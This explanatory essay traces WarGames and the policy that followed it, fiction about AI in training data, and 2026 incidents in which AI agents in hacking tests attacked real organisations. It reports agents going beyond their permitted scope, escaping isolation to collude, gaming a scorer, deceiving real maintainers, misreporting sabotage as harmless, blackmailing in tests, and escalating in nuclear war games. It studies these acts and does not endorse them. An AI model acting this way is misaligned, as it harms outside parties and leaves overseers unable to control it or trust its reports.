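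The directive is about keeping out intruders and eavesdroppers. Its released text, which has at least one deletion, mentions neither the film nor automated launches. It therefore does not support the claim of David Scott Lewis, the hacker on whom the writers partly based their hero, who told MEL Magazine that the government put more humans in the loop after Reagan saw the film.

Kaplan traces the directive directly to Reagan's question. An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), complicates this a little. According to a routing sheet of 7 September 1983, which doesn't mention the film, a member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, about twelve weeks after the showing at Camp David, and worked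 from an NSA draft. The sheet describes the addition of computers as a significant change in scope and the NSA's role as controversial.

The timing fits Kaplan's story quite well, since computers were the new part. But the NSA had its own reasons to want the job, and news of real break-ins came that summer. The film probably brought the subject to the president's attention sooner than Willis Ware's warnings would have, but it is much harder to show that the film affected what the officials wrote.

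Kaplan also overstates the directive, writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing all the nation's computers, including those of businesses and private individuals. The directive lets the NSA examine government systems, but the agency needs approval to examine another department's facilities. It directs the government only to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies.

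Congress was divided over National Security Decision Directive 145. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) told a House subcommittee that the directive was a positive step. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, did not want an intelligence agency overseeing civilian computers. He had some reason to worry, because the directive also covered information that was sensitive but not secret, and officials issued a separate policy on such information in 1986. Brooks sponsored the Computer Security Act of 1987, which overrode the directive and gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, the job of setting standards for most unclassified government systems.

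### The teenagers

In the summer of 1983 the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers and named themselves after their telephone area code. The Harvard Crimson (1984) reported that they had entered the computer of the Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York 80 times, read patients' records, and at least twice shut down a system that planned and monitored treatment. They also programmed the computer to accept the password "Joshua", which they evidently took from the film *WarGames*, though they may well have broken in even if they had never seen it.

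One of the group, seventeen-year-old Neal Patrick, testified before a House subcommittee on 26 September. According to the Associated Press (2015), when a subcommittee member asked at what point he had understood the ethics of what he was doing, he answered, "When the FBI was at my door."

Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees considering anti-hacking laws watched clips from *WarGames*. The House report on the 1984 computer crime bill also cites the film as a realistic picture of how a home computer could dial into other machines. Automatic dialling was the most accurate thing in the film, as Lasker and Parkes had learned about it from real hackers. They made up the computer that searches for launch codes.

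The subcommittee that heard Patrick had similar concerns. Its chairman, Dan Glickman, wrote the letter that opens the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The letter lists hackers, illegal bank transfers, stolen medical records, disrupted air traffic control and dangers to national security, but not a computer that misunderstands its task. The report also plays down intruders like the one in the film, finding that people with authorised access pose the greatest threat, despite the media attention given to hackers.

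The campaign for a computer crime law began before the film. A House subcommittee held a hearing on one such bill in September 1982, nine months before *WarGames* opened. *Attacks on computers*, a summary from the Los Alamos laboratory, counts six bills introduced in the House in 1983. In October 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against breaking into computers, as part of a larger crime bill. In 1986 it replaced that law with the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal law on the subject.

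Lawmakers had very little data. A White House (1983) memo from October notes that the FBI had no accurate statistics on computer crime because it did not record whether a crime involved a computer. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, the 1984 House report admitted that nobody could say how much computer crime there was, but called it a substantial problem with an "immense" potential to grow. Without figures, lawmakers must have found a popular film and a boy who had done much the same thing unusually good evidence.

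The media scholar Stephanie Schulte calls the reaction to *WarGames* a "media panic". In a passage that Mandel quotes, she finds that every major American news organisation asked officials whether the "WarGames Scenario" could happen. She argues that reporters and politicians came to think of computer networks as teenagers, full of promise and in need of supervision.

The critic Roger Ebert, whose review is quoted in *Computer Chronicles Revisited, Part 7*, took *WarGames* as a warning about "self-satisfied, sublimely confident thinking machines". But legislators could do something about the film's teenage hacker, because he had an identifiable real counterpart. The WOPR had none, and the Air Force could truthfully say that people still decided whether to launch. Congress turned to the danger of the machine much later, in April 2023, when four members introduced a bill to stop an artificial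 intelligence from launching a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

### The drone that killed its operator

A month later Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, seemed to report at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that something like the M-5 existed. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater summarised his talk on the society's website, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (2023).

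In Hamilton's story, a drone was training in a simulation to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles, and it scored points for each one. Sometimes the operator told it not to attack a target, so it missed out on those points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then penalized the drone for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

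The story spread around the world in early June. Vice reported in its headline that a drone had gone rogue and killed its operator in a simulated test, and some readers overlooked the word "simulated". An Air Force spokeswoman told Insider that the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken. He said the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

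Nobody would have been hurt even if the first version had been true, because the operator, the tower and the missiles would have existed only in the simulation. The story has a test and a struggle with the operator, but the drone never mistakes an exercise for a real battle. Like the WOPR, it acts only to raise its score. The story also has no ending apart from the spokeswoman's denial.

The story is also inconsistent. Hamilton said that the operator would tell the drone "yes" before it attacked. If the drone needed that approval, killing the operator would have left it unable to score. Killing him would help only if the drone was allowed to fire whenever he didn't veto the attack. McKittrick's missile silos work in much the same way.

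Few people worked this out, which was understandable. Hamilton's job was testing military AI, he described the events in the past tense, and his details about points and towers sounded like memories of a real project. Readers also knew the plot from science fiction, and the society had headed the passage with a question about whether Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, was already here. In the same week, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that AI might pose a risk of extinction. Specialists had a better reason to believe Hamilton, since they knew of many real programs that had earned points in ways their designers never intended. The Air Force denied the story, but people would have expected it to do so even if the story were true.

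### Whether the films change minds

In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55 per cent opposed weapons that choose their own targets and 26 per cent were in favour. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and people on both sides of the debate have suspected that science fiction films help turn the public against such weapons.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects public opinion in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They asked Americans which films with frightening armed machines they had seen and what they thought of real autonomous weapons, and they reminded some people of popular culture before asking about the weapons. People who had seen more of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and the link was stronger among the heaviest viewers who had been given the reminder.

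The researchers randomly assigned who got the reminder, but they couldn't control who had spent years watching films about killer robots. People who already distrust machines may enjoy those films because they share the films' outlook. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that reminding people of the films can influence their opinions, at least among enthusiasts, but weaker evidence that the films produced those opinions.

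Public opinion on autonomous weapons also depends on things other than films. Michael Horowitz, in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), found that Americans became more supportive of developing them if other countries were doing so, and more supportive of using them if this would protect American troops.

A stronger design randomly assigns people to receive the fiction or not. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did this in *Science Fiction Reduces the Eeriness of Android Robots* (2015). Before 75 people met a humanlike robot, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet and the rest read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. The experiment was small and the robot harmless, so the result doesn't show how *Kill Command* affects an audience, but it does show that fiction about machines need not make people more afraid of them.

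### Stories in the training data

The stories may also affect the machines. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web and almost certainly including plot summaries of *WarGames* and arguments about the M-5. Developers then train the model to answer as an AI assistant. If most of the text about AIs in its training data shows them turning on their operators, the model might learn that behaviour as part of the role. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this risk in a 2025 essay, *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues aims its developers don't want.

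Nathan Hu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried a version of this in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating on the task. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Anthropic's model, Claude, often cheats this way, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating without demonstrating it. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. The usual later training removed the worst of this, but some milder effects remained.

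In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, varying the amount of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI in each one's training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers described situations to the models and asked what an AI should do. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised that figure, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. Later training as an assistant reduced these differences but did not remove them.

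This is the best evidence so far that what people write about AI can influence how an AI answers. But choosing an answer about a hypothetical situation is very different from controlling a real system. The researchers also used documents written for the experiment, in much higher concentrations than on the web. Text about misbehaving AI includes much besides fiction, such as news reports and safety researchers' own papers.

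Anthropic disclosed in the *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) that an early version of Opus 4 sometimes brought up details from a fictional scenario the company had invented for an earlier experiment on deceptive AI. Transcripts of that experiment had accidentally got into the training data, and the model was in effect continuing the fiction. Anthropic gave it further training to stop this.

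In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) and its announcement, Anthropic said it believed that earlier models had resorted to blackmail in tests because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. It reported that such behaviour became rarer when it trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because such training could also improve a model whose faults came from somewhere else.

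Anthropic also addresses the stories in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, where it writes that the model can be different from "stereotypes and stories about AIs". None of these experiments isolates the plot in which a machine mistakes an exercise for a war. To measure that plot's effect, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with stories about the M-5 and the WOPR in its training data and one without, and then test both in a drill.

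## What AI systems under test have done with the line between test and reality

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organisations or people during tests. The tests were hacking exercises and involved no weapons. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Testers use these exercises to learn how much harm a model could do, so they often switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks.

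The models worked as agents, meaning they carried out a task in many steps by running programs and reading the results. They also wrote out their reasoning as they worked. The reports' claims about what a model believed are based mostly on this written reasoning, which can be incomplete. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models often did not mention it in their reasoning.

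### Real companies taken for part of the exercise

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the practice networks.

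In the stories, the machine usually either isn't told that it's in an exercise or doesn't act on that information. These models mistook real targets for part of an exercise because they believed Anthropic's instructions, which clearly but wrongly described the task as one. Ender Wiggin makes the same mistake in *Ender's Game*, but his teachers know that what they tell him is false, whereas Anthropic didn't know that its instructions were.

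The models could not easily have corrected the mistake by noticing that the targets looked realistic. As Anthropic points out, practice networks often include realistic details, so a convincing company website is about as likely in a good simulation as on the real internet. The three models involved behaved differently once there were better signs that the targets were real.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had noted that if the internet were real, this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections. It also took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. When automated scanners installed the package,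 it assumed they were part of the test too.

Anthropic's report doesn't establish whether Mythos 5 wanted to carry on or simply made a mistake. The phrase "convinced itself" almost suggests that it wanted to, but a model that was only mistaken could have given the same bad reasons. Anthropic does say that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed.

In four runs, Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the invented target. It took passwords and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic's later analysis gives this as the reason the model kept going, but Anthropic's account of the incident reports such reasoning in only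 those two runs.

Opus 4.7 distinguished a real system from a simulated one and acted anyway, though in at least two runs it seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do. The stories rarely separate whether a target is real from whether attacking it is allowed, because nobody in a fleet exercise may fire on a friendly ship at full power. But in computer security, companies pay people to attack their real systems, so a model that correctly identifies a real target still has to work out whether it has permission.

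The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then noticed that the machine it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. An honestly mistaken machine should recognize its error and stop, which the M-5 did not do.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That describes the third case fairly, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had noticed the operational failure and carried on. The company also says its newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

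### The developers in the British test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. AISI had given the agents internet access, and in 10 of the runs they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

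In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. One of the project's human maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

It is unclear whether the agent knew that the maintainers were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes its reasoning about GitHub, a website where programmers share code: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." In Anthropic's test, the same model had treated the year 2026 as evidence that its setting was fake. According to iTnews, the agent still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test scenario. Both conclusions could be true, since a test designer could put invented developers on a real website.

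The agent's lies also don't show whether it knew it was dealing with real people, because it would have had to fool a scripted developer in much the same way. AISI describes the evidence as mixed, and its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, calls it uncertain "to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people". So this case can't yet be classed as either a mistake or a knowing attack on strangers.

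Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the result entirely unsurprising because the agents had open internet access and no filters. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

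The difficulty of the task may also have contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. But AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions did the same in other runs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a much clearer idea of what they were doing. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

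Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the required way. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. They thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting access to the scorer, or information about it, as a reason.

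The agents' one false belief was that the scorer would check how they had found the text, and they attacked a real company to pass that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI never checked this, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

METR found strong evidence that agents often recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and found no agent that had decided it was an intended part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but argued that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. At least one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

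These agents resemble the WOPR more than the M-5, because correcting their view of the target would have changed nothing. But the WOPR stops playing when it finds that it can't win, whereas many of the agents looked for a way to cheat after concluding that their tasks were impossible. Some also risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help only other agents, and a few described this as altruistic.

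METR's researchers had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on AI models to do most of the reading, which is an unusual weakness in their evidence. Their main assistant was GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR says Sol made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and may have misled the researchers without their noticing. But METR also had the agents' own words, some of which leave little room for interpretation.

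### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's belief, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it rather than using it. Researchers worry about it because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass the test. The Anthropic incidents show that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 called its attack unacceptable if the internet was real, but went ahead after deciding that the internet was not real.

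In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in the simplest way, by asking models about it. They showed models 1,000 prompts and records of AI conversations, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Their measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's best models at the time, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. A good score also doesn't show that a model would consider whether it was being tested if nobody had asked.

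Researchers can also read a model's reasoning and compare how it behaves when it mentions a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because a model already likely to refuse might also be more likely to call the situation a test.

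A third method tests the cause more directly by changing the model itself. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns linked to recognising a test and suppressed them, and misbehaviour increased somewhat in some tests. This is better evidence that awareness of being tested was restraining the model, though suppressing part of a network might disturb other things as well.

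None of this gives a tester a reliable way to know what a model would do unobserved. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. That is mildly reassuring, but a model that recognised the test could have behaved well for that reason. AISI names possible evaluation awareness as an important limitation of another set of sabotage tests.

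In the same tests, AISI gave models a record of earlier work that already included reasoning about sabotage and let them continue. When Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, carried on with the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless 65 per cent of the time, contradicting its own reasoning. A tester who read only what it told its user would have missed much of the sabotage. The figure for two other Claude models was between 5 and 8 per cent, and AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

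### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also given language models a job much closer to the WOPR's. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulated world of eight invented countries. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries, choosing from a list of diplomatic and military actions each turn. Every model showed some tendency to escalate, even from a neutral start, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. One of the models was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training as an assistant, so its conduct is weak evidence of how products that people use would behave.

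In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would really do from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first.

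| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats or beyond | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages in the last three rows are shares of the times each model played a side, which seems to have been 14. If so, the 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is two cases and the 7 per cent for Gemini is one.

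GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the rules. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a last turn, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe under one time limit may be dangerous under another. He concedes in a footnote that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in the scenarios.

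No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After a nuclear action, the other side reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model. The opponent saw the attack and had to guess whether it was intentional. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, though each time it had already chosen a drastic action. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. In several games, Claude planned to use its own accident as cover for a deliberate escalation.

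### Objections to the crisis games

A single deliberate choice of all-out war is too little evidence to compare the models. The models' "personalities", as Payne calls them, are also hard to separate from the parts he gave them. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it treated unpredictability as a tool, but the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini was playing that leader in at least some of the quoted passages. One of his examples of Gemini's thinking comes, according to its footnote, from a game Claude played against itself. Claude was playing the unpredictable leader at the time and talked in much the same way.

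Every game in Payne's simulation had a winner, unlike the WOPR's simulated wars. A model could win with a nuclear strike, so a model playing to win had a reason to launch one. The models may have reasoned quite well about the game, and their play may reveal little about how they regard nuclear war.

Payne calls the models' rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but people playing the same game would be a better comparison than history. By Payne's account, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and the models were significantly more aggressive. That study used older models and a simpler exercise, so it doesn't show how people would have played Payne's game.

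Even a perfect game might not predict what a model would do with real weapons. Invented states and a list of moves make it fairly obvious that nobody will die, and players, like David Lightman in *WarGames*, do things in games that they would never do otherwise. A model might likewise be more careful with real missiles, or less careful if it had been behaving well for the testers. Since the error could be in either direction, nobody can correct for it by assuming that real conduct would be better or worse than in the game.

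A real headquarters would also probably use a model for different work. Payne writes that armed forces are exploring AI for analysis and planning, where it would advise people instead of choosing from a list of attacks. Its advice could still be dangerous, but only if somebody accepted it.

A model's conduct in a declared simulation should be a good guide to its conduct with real equipment in one situation, when someone has connected the simulation to the equipment without telling the model. Anthropic accidentally connected simulations to the internet in this way, and for much of each run its models did to real companies what they would have done to invented ones.
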